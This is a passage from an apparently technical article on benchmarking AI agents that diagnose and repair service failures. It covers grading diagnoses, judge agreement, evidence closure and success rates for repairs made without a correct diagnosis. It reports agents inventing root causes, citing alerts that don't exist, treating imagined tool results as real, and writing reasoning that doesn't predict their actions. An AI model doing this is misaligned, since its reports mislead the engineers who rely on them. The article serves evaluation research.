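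The adjustment has to be made problem by problem. Suppose another agent also solved nine problems, but only five of them were among the eight that restarts can solve. It would have solved four of the remaining ten, for an adjusted rate of 40%. Subtracting the script's overall rate from each agent's overall rate would give both agents the same result.

The 10% figure is rough because it rests on one success in ten problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. The number eight comes from reading Stratus's runs rather than from running a restart script on all 18 problems, and a script that also tried rollbacks might have solved more. An evaluator who builds this control should run the script as many times as the agent, since restarts may work one time and fail another.

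Evaluators who exclude a problem are not judging the agent that solved it. They would have to exclude the shop problem because a rollback repairs it, and this would also exclude run 1, even though its agent found the missing variable and restored it. Evaluators who want to keep such problems can report both rates.

### A lasting repair can still be lucky

Run 2 passes every check described so far, because PAYMENT_ADDR is still there after a restart. If rollbacks are permitted, the agent has stayed within its limits. The safety gate could fail the run only if the task listed the new discount-code field as something to preserve.

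The script control would flag run 2, because a rollback is a generic action, but it can't flag every lucky repair. An agent that misdiagnoses the failure as a memory shortage might raise checkout's memory limit by copying in the project's sample configuration, which also happens to include PAYMENT_ADDR, instead of editing the one setting. That repair would be narrow and permanent, and no script of restarts and rollbacks would have made it, but the agent's diagnosis would still be wrong.

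Incident-Arena may contain cases like this. In 73 runs, the agent passed both gates without carrying out all the actions in the known solution. It may have found another valid repair in some of these runs and been lucky in others, but we can't distinguish the two from the results without graded diagnoses.

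## Collect and grade the diagnosis

To find out how many working repairs followed a correct diagnosis, an evaluator needs a diagnosis from every run and a way to grade it. The grading method strongly affects the count. In runs 2 and 4 of the shop example, the agent blames a memory shortage in checkout, which is the right service but the wrong fault. At least one well-known benchmark would count that diagnosis as correct.

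### When to ask for it

SREGym collects the diagnosis before the repair. ITBench's own agent works in the same order, with one part writing a diagnosis report and another using it to plan the repair. An agent that has to give its diagnosis first can't infer it from whichever repair happened to succeed.

However, an early diagnosis misses everything the agent learns later. In the SREGym runs without added noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 114 seconds on average to submit a diagnosis and 771 seconds to mitigate the failure. The grade therefore describes what the agent believed near the start, so run 5, whose agent corrected itself, looks the same as run 2.

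Asking for the diagnosis early may also change the repair. Clark and colleagues describe a greedy habit that begins once an agent has written down a candidate cause, and an agent that wasn't asked for one might have kept looking. An evaluator could test this by running the same agents on the same problems without the diagnosis step and comparing how often their repairs pass.

If the evaluator asks for the diagnosis only after the repair, the agent may give one that it worked out afterwards. After its rollback, the agent in run 2 could compare the two versions of checkout, notice that PAYMENT_ADDR is missing from the newer one, and submit a correct diagnosis. That diagnosis would be useful to the developers, but it would have played no part in the repair. The agent could also reach a wrong diagnosis this way. The rollback restarted checkout and freed its memory, so the agent might take the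 recovery as proof that memory was the problem.

Asking both times reveals more:

| Diagnosis before the first change | Diagnosis after the repair | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Run 1: the agent names the missing variable and restores it. |
| Wrong | Correct | Run 5: the agent corrects itself and then repairs the fault. Or run 2, if its agent compares the versions after the rollback. |
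| Wrong | Wrong | Run 2, if its agent never looks again. |
| Correct | Wrong | The agent names the variable, rolls back, and then credits the freed memory. |

Even with two diagnoses, an evaluator can't tell whether the agent corrected itself before the successful change or worked out the cause afterward. The evaluator could require the agent to state the suspected fault in one line before every change to the system. This would show when the agent changed its mind, but it would also make the agent commit itself more often, with the risk that Clark and colleagues describe.

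Microsoft's AIOpsLab makes diagnosis and mitigation separate tasks and scores each on its own. Clark and colleagues object that handling a real failure is one continuous process, in which earlier evidence and actions shape later decisions. Separate tasks also make it impossible to measure how often an agent gets both right in the same run, because the diagnosis and the mitigation come from different runs.

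### Labels and component names

The simplest way to grade a diagnosis is to have the agent choose from fixed labels, then check its choices against an answer key. In AIOpsLab's root-cause task, for example, the agent identifies the affected layer of the system and the type of fault. A program can grade these answers instantly and will always give the same answer the same grade.

Clark and colleagues found such grading brittle because labels are often ambiguous and overlap. In their experience, agents often report the right cause but lose the point because their wording doesn't match. In the shop, the missing variable could belong to the application layer, because checkout reads it, or to the layer below, because Kubernetes is supposed to supply it. Labels can also be too broad. "Misconfiguration" is correct for the missing variable, but it would be equally correct for a wrong password or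 port.

ITBench compares the component that the agent names with the component at fault. The February 2025 version could not yet automatically grade the agent's explanation of what was wrong with that component, though Jha and colleagues planned to use a judge model for this. GPT-4o's diagnosis rate of 13.81% therefore measures how often it named the right component. By this standard, the agents in runs 2 and 4 diagnosed the failure correctly because both named checkout, and run 2 would count as a diagnosed success.

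Jha and colleagues describe an agent making this kind of mistake. It blamed a memory limit when the real fault was corrupted web requests, and it cleared the alert by adding copies of the email service. A check of component names catches such an error only if the agent also blames the wrong component. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, also has agents identify the components responsible in its *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, a version of ITBench that uses recorded incidents.

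Grading the component and the cause separately can also give wrong diagnoses full marks when there are several faults. Suppose the checkout service is missing the PAYMENT_ADDR variable and the shopping-cart service has a wrong password. An agent that reports a wrong password in checkout and a missing variable in the cart service gets full marks for both components and causes, because it has named both services and both causes but paired them incorrectly.

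*CTBench* (2026), a benchmark for troubleshooting telecom networks, has a supplementary score that prevents this. It treats each location and its cause as one item, then divides the number of items that appear in both the agent's diagnosis and the answer key by the number that appear in either. The agent with the swapped faults would score zero. CTBench uses this score only to analyze errors, and its main scores grade locations and causes separately.

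### Matching on a graph

An exact match gives no credit for a near miss. Jha and colleagues therefore added a second score, Normalized Topology-Aware Match (NTAM), which uses a map of the system. On this map, or *graph*, each component is a point, and lines join components that are connected, for instance because one manages the other. NTAM runs from 0 to 1 and works roughly as follows:

- A named component earns more credit the closer it is to the correct one on the map. Components with few connections earn more, because naming one of them narrows the search further.
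- When the agent traces how the failure spread, finding the root cause counts for more than finding another component along the way.
- The agent loses credit if it names too many components or too few.

GPT-4o averaged 0.39 on NTAM for the root cause. Exact matches occurred in 13.81% of runs and can account for at most 0.14 of that score, so most of it came from partly right answers. Such answers may help an engineer, but they are weak evidence that an agent based its repair on the diagnosis. An agent that blames payment could earn partial credit because payment is directly connected to checkout, but no repair to payment would supply the variable missing from checkout.

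Clark and colleagues object mainly to the labor of annotating in detail how each failure spread. This annotation is prone to error and hard to do for many problems.

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) combines a graph with labels:

score = 100 · (0.4 · component + 0.3 · fault type + 0.3 · process),

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The component part gives partial credit for neighbors on the map, and the fault type is one of 28 classes. The process part measures whether the agent traced the expected chain of causes and cited the expected evidence. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, likewise evaluate the investigation as well as the answer.

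The agent in run 2 would get 40 points for naming checkout and none for the fault type. If it traced the rest of the chain perfectly, it would reach 70. An agent that named both checkout and the missing variable but showed none of the expected reasoning would also score 70. To separate diagnosed from undiagnosed successes, an evaluator would therefore need to look at the component scores rather than the total.

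### SREGym's checklist

SREGym lets the agent write its diagnosis in its own words. A judge model receives that diagnosis, a description of the true fault and nine yes-or-no questions. For each question, the judge returns an answer, supporting evidence and a confidence level. Clark and colleagues based the questions on expert knowledge instead of having a language model write them.

Suppose the description of the true fault in the shop reads: "Checkout is missing PAYMENT_ADDR. It cannot reach the payment service, so every order fails." Here are two diagnoses to grade:

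- Diagnosis A: "Checkout is short of memory. It cannot reach the payment service, so every order fails."
- Diagnosis B: "Checkout is missing an environment variable, so every order fails."

The table paraphrases SREGym's questions and shows the answers that a careful judge should give.

| Group | Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Does it name the component where the fault began? | Yes | Yes |
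| Location | Does it tell that component apart from those that failed as a result? | Yes | Yes |
| Location | Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanism | Does it identify what went wrong, such as a missing variable? | No | Yes |
| Mechanism | Does it give the specifics, such as which variable? | No | No |
| Mechanism | Does it avoid blaming a different type of fault? | No | Yes |
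| Scope | Does it avoid blaming uninvolved components? | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Does it include every component that contributed or suffered? | Yes | No (omits payment) |
| Scope | Does it describe the impact correctly? | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **6/9** | **7/9** |

The score for each group *k* is the share of its questions that the judge answers with yes:

*s*ₖ = (yes answers in group *k*) / 3.

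The total score is the average of the three groups, and the diagnosis passes if

*S* = ⅓ · *s*₁ + ⅓ · *s*₂ + ⅓ · *s*₃ ≥ 7/9.

Each group has three questions, and a diagnosis needs seven yes answers out of nine to pass. Diagnosis A gets full marks for location and scope but zero for mechanism, so it fails with (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 6/9. Clark and colleagues chose this pass mark so that any diagnosis that misses an entire group fails, since the other two groups contain only six questions. Diagnosis B misses one question in each of two groups and passes with (1 + ⅔ + ⅔) / 3 = 7/9.

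A diagnosis can still pass without identifying the mechanism. A third diagnosis might read, "Checkout is misconfigured. It cannot reach the payment service, so every order fails." A strict judge would answer no to the first two mechanism questions, because the diagnosis doesn't say what is wrong with the configuration. The judge would answer yes to the third, because "misconfigured" isn't the wrong type of fault. With full marks for location and scope, the diagnosis scores 7/9 and passes, even though an agent could have written it after seeing one error message.

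Raising the pass mark to 8/9 would exclude this diagnosis, but it would also exclude diagnosis B, which identifies the mechanism. A better rule for detecting accidental success would keep the pass mark and require a yes to the question about what went wrong.

The group scores also show where agents go wrong. One SREGym problem simulates a failing disk, and the databases stored on it crash with input/output errors. Three agents each tried the problem three times without added noise. None of the nine diagnoses scored above 0.22, or two of the nine questions, and all of them scored zero for mechanism. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling, and none suggested faulty hardware.

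### How far to trust the judge

Clark and colleagues tested their usual judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 diagnoses that a human expert had graded independently. They also had GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 grade the same diagnoses.

| Pair | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and the expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and the expert | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and the expert | 85% | 0.70 |
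| Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. If 90 of 100 diagnoses were correct, a judge that passed everything without reading it would agree with the expert 90% of the time. Kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate to expect if each grader kept its overall share of passes but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that passes everything has *p*ₒ = *p*ₑ = 0.9, so its kappa is 0. For Sonnet 4.6 and the expert, the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.5, which gives (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90.

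That is a strong result, but it rests on only 100 diagnoses and one expert. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%, and we don't know how often a second expert would have agreed with the first.

GPT-5.4 differed from the expert on 15 diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on 12, but the two models differed from each other on only 3. Since each verdict is either pass or fail, all 12 of Kimi K2.5's disagreements with the expert must also be GPT-5.4's. Clark and colleagues conclude from the models' close agreement that the verdict depends mainly on the checklist and not on the model that applies it, but the two models consistently apply the checklist in a way that the expert doesn't.

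By the same arithmetic, all three models disagreed with the expert on four diagnoses. The expert may have been wrong about those four, or the models may share a weakness. On eight others, Sonnet agreed with the expert and both other models disagreed. The choice of judge still matters, because replacing Sonnet with GPT-5.4 would change 12 of the 100 verdicts.

Sonnet 4.6 also powers two of the four agents that Clark and colleagues evaluated, Claude Code and one version of Stratus. It might accept wrong explanations from these agents because they resemble its own or because it makes the same mistake. Its high agreement with the expert makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one could affect the ranking. Without added noise, Claude Code diagnosed 72.6% of problems correctly and Codex, which uses GPT-5.4, diagnosed 70.0%. This 2.6-point gap is smaller than the 5% of verdicts on which Sonnet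 and the expert differed.

The other two judges can't settle this because neither is neutral. Codex also runs on GPT-5.4, and the other version of Stratus runs on Kimi K2.5. The published agreement rates also pool the diagnoses of all agents. A better test would report, for each agent, how many diagnoses the judge passed and the expert failed, and how many the judge failed and the expert passed. The direction of disagreement matters because a judge that is too strict counts diagnosed successes as undiagnosed, which distorts any success rate calculated for wrong diagnoses.

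Judges can agree far less on other tasks. Fu and colleagues had four models search for exploits. GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3% of runs as suspicious or worse and Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0%, with a kappa of 0.12. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 put only 51% of runs in the same category, but they ranked the runs by suspicion in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85), so they mostly disagreed about how suspicious a run had to be for each category. SREGym's judges have an easier task because they compare a diagnosis with a known answer and use specific questions as a guide.

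### The case against grading diagnoses

Fu and colleagues gave up grading diagnoses because their text patterns proved brittle. A pattern that matches "PAYMENT_ADDR" would accept the wrong diagnosis "PAYMENT_ADDR is fine, so the problem must be memory" and reject the correct one "checkout has lost the address of the payment service". A judge model would handle both sentences better, but its verdicts can vary, while a fixed check of the repair always gives the same verdict on the same measurements.

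In *Executable Ground Truth*, Dhatri C and Yashwanth object that most benchmarks score an agent's description instead of its effect on the world. In their benchmark, *TraceRoot*, the agent reads logs and edits the faulty source file. A script then tries to reproduce the failure end to end, and the agent passes if the failure no longer occurs.

Dhatri C and Yashwanth tested six models on five incidents. Three models with reasoning enabled solved all five, and three without it solved one each. The weaker models failed mainly because they never finished, and the researchers say an evaluator who grades only reports would miss this. Five incidents are too few to compare models closely, but the result is a good argument for always checking the repair. It doesn't show that evaluators can skip the diagnosis, because the three models with perfect scores may have understood all five incidents or may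 have found some of the patches by trial and error.

Evaluators who check only the repair will also miss an invented cause whenever the agent's restart or rollback happens to work. In ORCA-bench, a 2026 benchmark by Gong and colleagues that uses recorded incident data, the weakest model made up an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports, as cited by Fu and colleagues. The benchmark includes 884 cases with a fault and 195 without one, so evaluators can see whether an agent will report that nothing is wrong.

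SREGym grades the diagnosis and the repair separately. If the judge misreads a diagnosis, the joint success rate will be wrong for that run, but the verdict on the repair will not change.

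## Check whether the evidence supports the diagnosis

Even a correct diagnosis can be a guess. In the shop example, a missing PAYMENT_ADDR would explain the error message "cannot reach the payment service", but so would a mistyped address, a blocked connection or a crashed payment service. To find out whether the agent in run 1 ruled out these other causes, an evaluator has to look at what the agent inspected.

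### How Cloud-OpsBench scores an investigation

Wang and colleagues designed Cloud-OpsBench to measure this. It has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two demonstration applications, OnlineBoutique (a shop with 11 services) and TrainTicket (a booking system with 41). For each case, they caused the fault in a real Kubernetes cluster, confirmed that it had taken effect, and recorded what twelve diagnostic tools returned, including logs, alerts, configuration files and source code. The agent calls the same tools and receives the recorded responses. An average case contains about 600 responses on OnlineBoutique and 1,700 on TrainTicket, so the agent has to choose which to request.

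The answer key names the faulty component and the type of fault, and a diagnosis is correct only if both match. The key also lists *milestones*, the facts that an investigator must establish to confirm the fault. Milestones are joined with AND if all of them are necessary, or with OR if they are alternative routes to the same conclusion. Each milestone can be observed in about three ways on average, because the same fact often appears in the output of several tools. The annotators found these alternatives by searching every recorded response. Two practitioners then reviewed each annotation, and a third settled disagreements. This process changed 9.4% of the annotations.

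*Milestone coverage* measures how much of the required evidence the agent saw. An observed milestone scores 1 and a missing one scores 0. An AND condition scores the average of its parts, and an OR condition scores the highest of its parts. *Evidence closure* is 1 if coverage is 1, and 0 otherwise.

One case involves the currency service in OnlineBoutique. Kubernetes forwards requests for a service to pods with particular labels, and a rule called a *selector* states which labels. Here the selector asks for "app=currencyservice" and "env=production", but the pods lack the second label, so requests have nowhere to go. The milestones are:

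- M₁: the service has no pods behind it.
- M₂: the selector requires both labels.
- M₃: the pods lack the label "env=production".
- M₄: the application's configuration file shows the selector and the pod labels together.

The agent has to establish M₁ AND (M₄ OR (M₂ AND M₃)). Suppose it sees that the service has no pods, reads the selector and correctly reports a mismatch, but never checks the pods' labels. It has established M₁ and M₂, so

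coverage = ½ · [1 + max(0, ½ · (1 + 0))] = ½ · (1 + ½) = 0.75,

and closure is 0.

An agent did this in a similar case. The selector for the shipping service was "app=shipping_service", while the pods had the label "app=shippingservice". The agent saw the selector and the absence of pods, and diagnosed the mismatch without looking at a pod. The underscore was a good clue, but a service also has no pods behind it if they have been scaled to zero or fail their health checks, and Cloud-OpsBench includes both faults.

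### Correct answers without complete evidence

The November 2026 version of the paper compares eleven models, all running in the same simple agent limited to 20 steps. The table shows three of them. The first column of percentages is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Application | Correct, complete evidence | Correct, incomplete evidence | Wrong, complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
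| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OnlineBoutique | 35% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | TrainTicket | 39% | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (April 2025) | OnlineBoutique | 33% | 9.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-14B (April 2025) | TrainTicket | 21% | 3.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | OnlineBoutique | 56% | 15.7% | 8.0% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses on OnlineBoutique lacked some of the required evidence. GPT-5 stopped after fewer than six steps on average and almost never repeated a query. Qwen3-14B took about 14 steps and repeated a quarter of its queries. It gathered complete evidence more often than GPT-5 (55% of cases against 39%) but often drew the wrong conclusion from it. An evaluator who scored only the evidence would therefore rank Qwen3-14B above GPT-5 on this application, even though GPT-5 was right far more often.

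The program that runs the model also makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues tested GLM-5.1, a 2026 open-weight model, in several agents with up to 50 tool calls. On TrainTicket, GLM-5.1 reached closure in 38% of cases in the simple agent and 81% in Codex, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. Codex used about 60% more text per case. GPT-5 might also have gathered more evidence in a program that prompted it to keep looking.

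### How many of them were guesses?

To find out why evidence was missing, Wang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen runs in which GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.5-27B had been correct without closure. In 73% the agent stopped at an informative log entry or event without tracing it back to the faulty setting or resource. In 22% it guessed from evidence that also fitted other faults. In 5% it established the cause by a valid route that the annotators missed. Crediting those runs would raise the closure rates by less than two percentage points.

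Not all of the 73% are lucky guesses. If checkout's log contained "PAYMENT_ADDR is not set", an agent that stopped there would have a good reason for its diagnosis. But it wouldn't know whether the variable was missing from the configuration or misspelled there, which affects the repair. Wang and colleagues require the direct check for that reason, and they deliberately don't credit an agent with closure if it reaches the answer by ruling out the alternatives.

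The 22% are closer to what most people would call guessing. If the same share holds for GPT-5's results on OnlineBoutique, such cases make up about 7% of the total, far below the 33.1% that lacked closure. This estimate is rough because the audit pooled three models and both applications.

In one run, an agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the product catalog's code. It had seen response times rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, but a slow network could also have caused that. The agent never opened the source code, which contained a three-second pause.

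The result also depends on how much evidence the evaluator requires. In DataTrace, the benchmark of faults in data pipelines, Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer a lucky guess if the agent inspected less than half of the accepted path from cause to symptom. In their example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The path runs through the rates, the payments and the revenue table. An agent that names the rates table after inspecting one of the three has covered a third of the path, so its answer counts as a lucky guess.

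Seven proprietary models found the cause in 48% of DataTrace cases on average, and this rule classed an average of 18% of each model's correct answers as lucky guesses. The shipping-service agent would have passed under this rule because it made two of the three observations on its route. Cloud-OpsBench's stricter rule therefore accounts for some of the gap between this 18% and GPT-5's rate of nearly half, though the faults and models also differ.

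An agent can also collect all the required evidence without using it. Extra queries never lower milestone coverage, so an agent that ran every tool on every component would reach closure without understanding anything. Two other scores help expose this. One credits only facts established after their prerequisites, which lowers GPT-5's average on OnlineBoutique from 0.70 to 0.62. The other is the share of queries that contributed required evidence, which would be very low for an agent that ran everything.

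### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Cloud-OpsBench shows which observations are missing, but not why an agent with the right observations reaches the wrong answer. Three studies used recorded incidents and classified the reasoning errors in agents' records: *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues), *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), and *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

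| Study | Runs | Runs examined for errors | Who classified the errors | Models in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1,675 | All | Claude Code, with checks by the researchers | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B, Solar Pro 2 |
| Riddell and colleagues | 48,000 | 3,073 | GPT-5, with 30 runs checked by two researchers | Six open-weight models with 3 to 104 billion parameters |
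| Lu and colleagues | 5,000 | 154, all with a wrong diagnosis | Two researchers, with a model helping to retrieve evidence | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus |

Kim and colleagues found that agents misinterpreted data in 71.2% of runs, left out a relevant component or measurement in 63.9%, and mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9%. Even the best model correctly identified all three of the component, time and reason in only 12.5% of incidents. Each of the five models misinterpreted data in at least two thirds of its runs, and all of them ran in the same agent program, so the researchers blame the program more than the models.

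Lu and colleagues have the most recent frontier model of the three studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their results give the model more weight. They ran it and Qwen3.5-Plus in the same agent on 500 TrainTicket incidents. Sonnet named the right service in 90.0% of them and Qwen in 79.2%. The failures also differed:

| Error among the 500 runs of each model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
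| Wrong diagnosis | 50 | 104 |
| Wrong, and skipped a needed check of a resource such as memory | 17 | 66 |
| Wrong, and misread what a measurement meant for the service reporting it | 43 | 64 |
| Wrong, and invented a kind of fault outside the permitted list | 41 | 21 |

The counts in the lower three rows were calculated from published percentages, and one run can appear in several rows. Sonnet skipped far fewer checks, so most of its remaining failures came from misreading evidence or inventing a fault. A closure score would detect the skipped checks but not the misreadings. If other strong models fail the same way, closure will explain fewer of their wrong diagnoses, though it will still identify correct answers with little supporting evidence.

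Even when Sonnet named the right service, it often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues compared the links between services in the agent's account with the links that their annotators had established:

link score = 2 · (links in both) / (links the agent reported + links in the annotated path).

If a fault spread along two links and an agent reports two links, one of them correct, the agent scores 2 · 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. In runs where the agent identified the right service, Sonnet averaged 0.67 and Qwen 0.66. The better model identified the faulty service more often but explained the spread no better. The agent did not have to verify the links it reported, so this score measures whether its explanation was correct, not whether it had evidence for it.

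Correct runs can also contain reasoning errors. In a follow-up, Lu and colleagues classified 684 runs on a different set of incidents, with six agents and two models. Runs with a correct diagnosis averaged 0.71 kinds of error, compared with 3.29 for runs with a wrong one. An error in the record is therefore a reason to examine a correct run more closely, but it doesn't prove that the answer was luck.

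Riddell and colleagues found that a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when the agent fixed on one hypothesis too early, repeated itself without progress, chose its evidence arbitrarily or failed to revise a belief that later evidence contradicted. Runs flagged for insufficient evidence were more often correct than other runs because of how they were scored. Each agent had to offer three hypotheses, and a run counted as correct if any of them was right and was flagged if any was poorly supported. The correct hypothesis and the poorly supported one could be different, so this result doesn't measure how often agents guessed correctly by luck.

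Attempts to correct these errors suggest that it is easier to get agents to examine more data than to interpret it correctly. Kim and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to form a hypothesis for each kind of measurement in 70 banking incidents. The agent examined more kinds of measurement, but misinterpreted the data about as often as before. Lu and colleagues added a summary of the available data and two rounds of self-checking. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark they tested. On the follow-up incidents, the share of runs that claimed a link between services without testing it fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, but the share that misread a measurement's meaning did not fall significantly.

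### Whether to believe the agent's written reasoning

Agents usually write out their reasoning as they work, but this may not show the real basis of a diagnosis. The three studies give reasons for caution, though none tested this directly, for instance by checking whether a clue that changed the agent's answer also appeared in its explanation.

Kim and colleagues warned the agent about common errors, such as accepting the first anomaly as the cause. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its written reasoning but still made the same errors. What it wrote did not reliably predict what it did, although this doesn't show that it gave a false reason for any particular answer.

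Some of the evidence that agents cite is invented. Riddell and colleagues list errors such as citing alerts that don't exist and treating imagined tool results as real. In one type of agent, the small model Qwen3-4B used its tools to explore the map of the system in only 23.4% of runs, although every diagnosis had to trace the fault's path through that map. An evaluator can catch such inventions by comparing the agent's text with the log of tool calls. Lu and colleagues took a similar precaution when they had a model label the purpose of 92,501 database queries, telling it to rely on the query and the result, not on the agent's description.

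The log shows what the agent saw, but not which observation led to its answer. A judge model that reads the whole log may not be able to identify that observation either. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on agents that search a code repository for the files relevant to a bug report. They used the same judge and instructions throughout, and varied only whether the judge could see the steps after the one it was judging. Seeing the later steps moved the judge's verdict to a later step in 59 of 70 runs. With the full log, 90% of the steps it picked involved a file from the answer key, compared with 41% for the baseline. They conclude that the judge picks steps that look relevant, which need not be the steps that changed the outcome.

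They also tried to measure the effect of individual steps by replaying runs from 190 points, eight times each. After correction for the number of tests, no step had a detectable effect. Eight replays may have been too few to detect one, and half of the measured segments showed no variation.

The same bias could affect a judge that reads all of run 2. Because it knows the rollback worked, the judge might treat opening the release history as the decisive insight, even though the agent was still blaming memory at that point. An evaluator can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the record up to the diagnosis, without the repair's outcome, and asking whether that evidence supports the diagnosis.

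### Recorded incidents or live systems

Evidence closure is easiest to score on recorded incidents, but agents that repair services work on live ones. Wang and colleagues argue for recordings because the same fault can look different each time it occurs in a live system, or cause no failure at all. For example, if an evaluator marks one machine as unavailable to new pods, Kubernetes may place them on another machine. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of 800 planned cases because the fault produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. With a recording, two agents that make the same query get the same response, so a difference in their results is more likely to come from the agents. Because a recording is finite, annotators can also find every response that reveals a required fact.

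Clark and colleagues built SREGym on live systems, where an agent can learn from a failed repair, as in run 5. Cloud-OpsBench uses recordings, so the agent in run 5 could not have raised the memory limit or placed a test order there. It could have found the missing variable only by reading the recording.

This restriction may matter most when a fault leaves little evidence. TrainTicket's hardest cases are performance faults that Wang and colleagues created with ChaosBlade, a disruption tool similar to Chaos Mesh. The pods can look healthy, and the recordings contain no explicit sign of the tool. GPT-5 diagnosed none of these cases, and the best model diagnosed 29%. On a live system, an agent could send its own requests between services and time them. We don't know how much that would help, because nobody has compared the same agents on recorded and live versions of these faults.

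Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings exclude faults whose diagnosis depends on long-term history or on events after the recording ended, and that each case has only one fault. The tools return data only for queries the researchers recorded, and return an error or an empty result for any others. An agent could mistake an empty result for a fact about the system, although the recordings cover the valid queries for the components in each case.

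In a live system, by contrast, an early restart can remove evidence that the agent needs later, so two agents given the same fault may soon face different systems. An annotator also can't list in advance everything an agent might learn by experimenting. If the agent in run 5 had never opened checkout's configuration but had shown through careful tests that only the address was missing, it might get no credit under a fixed list of observations.

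Recordings also can't show whether a repair works, so they can't supply a joint success rate. To get one, an evaluator could write milestones for a live benchmark and check them against the tool results from each run. For the shop, the milestones could be that orders fail at the payment step and that either checkout's configuration lacks PAYMENT_ADDR or the running program has no value for it. The evaluator would save every tool result with a timestamp, then check which milestones the agent had reached when it submitted its diagnosis and which it had reached just before the change that restored service. In run 5, these checks would show that the agent had not observed the missing variable when it submitted its diagnosis but had observed it before the repair.

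## Calculate how often fixes succeed without a correct diagnosis

Once every run has a verdict on its diagnosis and another on its repair, an evaluator can count how often repairs work despite a wrong diagnosis. SREGym supplies both verdicts for each run. Write *D* for a correct diagnosis and *M* for a mitigation that passes the outcome check. Three measures then describe how the two are related:

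- P(*M* | *D*) is the share of correctly diagnosed runs in which the repair worked.
- P(*M* | ¬*D*), where ¬ means "not", is the share of misdiagnosed runs in which the repair worked anyway.
- P(¬*D* | *M*) is the share of working repairs that came with a wrong diagnosis, or the *undiagnosed share* for short.

### SREGym's runs

Clark and colleagues tested four agent-model pairs: Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus with Kimi K2.5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each pair tried all 90 problems three times without background disturbances and three times with them, which makes eight configurations of 270 runs each. Each run was limited to 30 minutes.

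In the disturbed runs, the benchmark starts two randomly chosen disturbances every five minutes and stops them after two minutes. They include pod crashes and short spells of heavy load. The system recovers from them by itself, and an agent has to work out that they are not the fault.

Clark and colleagues publish percentages, but the counts behind them are easy to recover. One run in 270 is 0.37 percentage points, so a percentage with one decimal place fits only one whole number of runs. Stratus with Sonnet, undisturbed, diagnosed 61.5% of its runs correctly (166), mitigated 78.5% (212) and did both in 54.8% (148). Subtraction gives the rest of this table, which is a recalculation:

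| Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, undisturbed | Repair worked | Repair failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis correct** | 148 | 18 | 166 |
| **Diagnosis wrong** | 64 | 40 | 104 |
| **Total** | 212 | 58 | 270 |

The three measures come from the same table with different denominators:

P(*M* | *D*) = 148 / 166 = 0.892

P(*M* | ¬*D*) = 64 / 104 = 0.615

P(¬*D* | *M*) = 64 / 212 = 0.302

Without the joint figure of 148, the undiagnosed share could have been anything from 22% to 49%.

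### All eight configurations

The counts and the last column in the next table are recalculations. Clark and colleagues published the other two measures, and the counts reproduce 15 of their 16 values exactly. The exception is P(*M* | *D*) for undisturbed Claude Code, which they print as 0.836, but 164/196 rounds to 0.837.

| Agent | Disturbed | Correct diagnoses | Working repairs | Both | Undiagnosed successes | P(*M* \| *D*) | P(*M* \| ¬*D*) | P(¬*D* \| *M*) |
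|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus (Sonnet 4.6) | No | 166 | 212 | 148 | 64 | 0.892 | 0.615 | 30% |
| Stratus (Sonnet 4.6) | Yes | 139 | 165 | 107 | 58 | 0.770 | 0.443 | 35% |
| Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | No | 109 | 109 | 74 | 35 | 0.679 | 0.217 | 32% |
| Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | Yes | 103 | 113 | 72 | 41 | 0.699 | 0.246 | 36% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | No | 196 | 204 | 164 | 40 | 0.837 | 0.541 | 20% |
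| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Yes | 169 | 206 | 145 | 61 | 0.858 | 0.604 | 30% |
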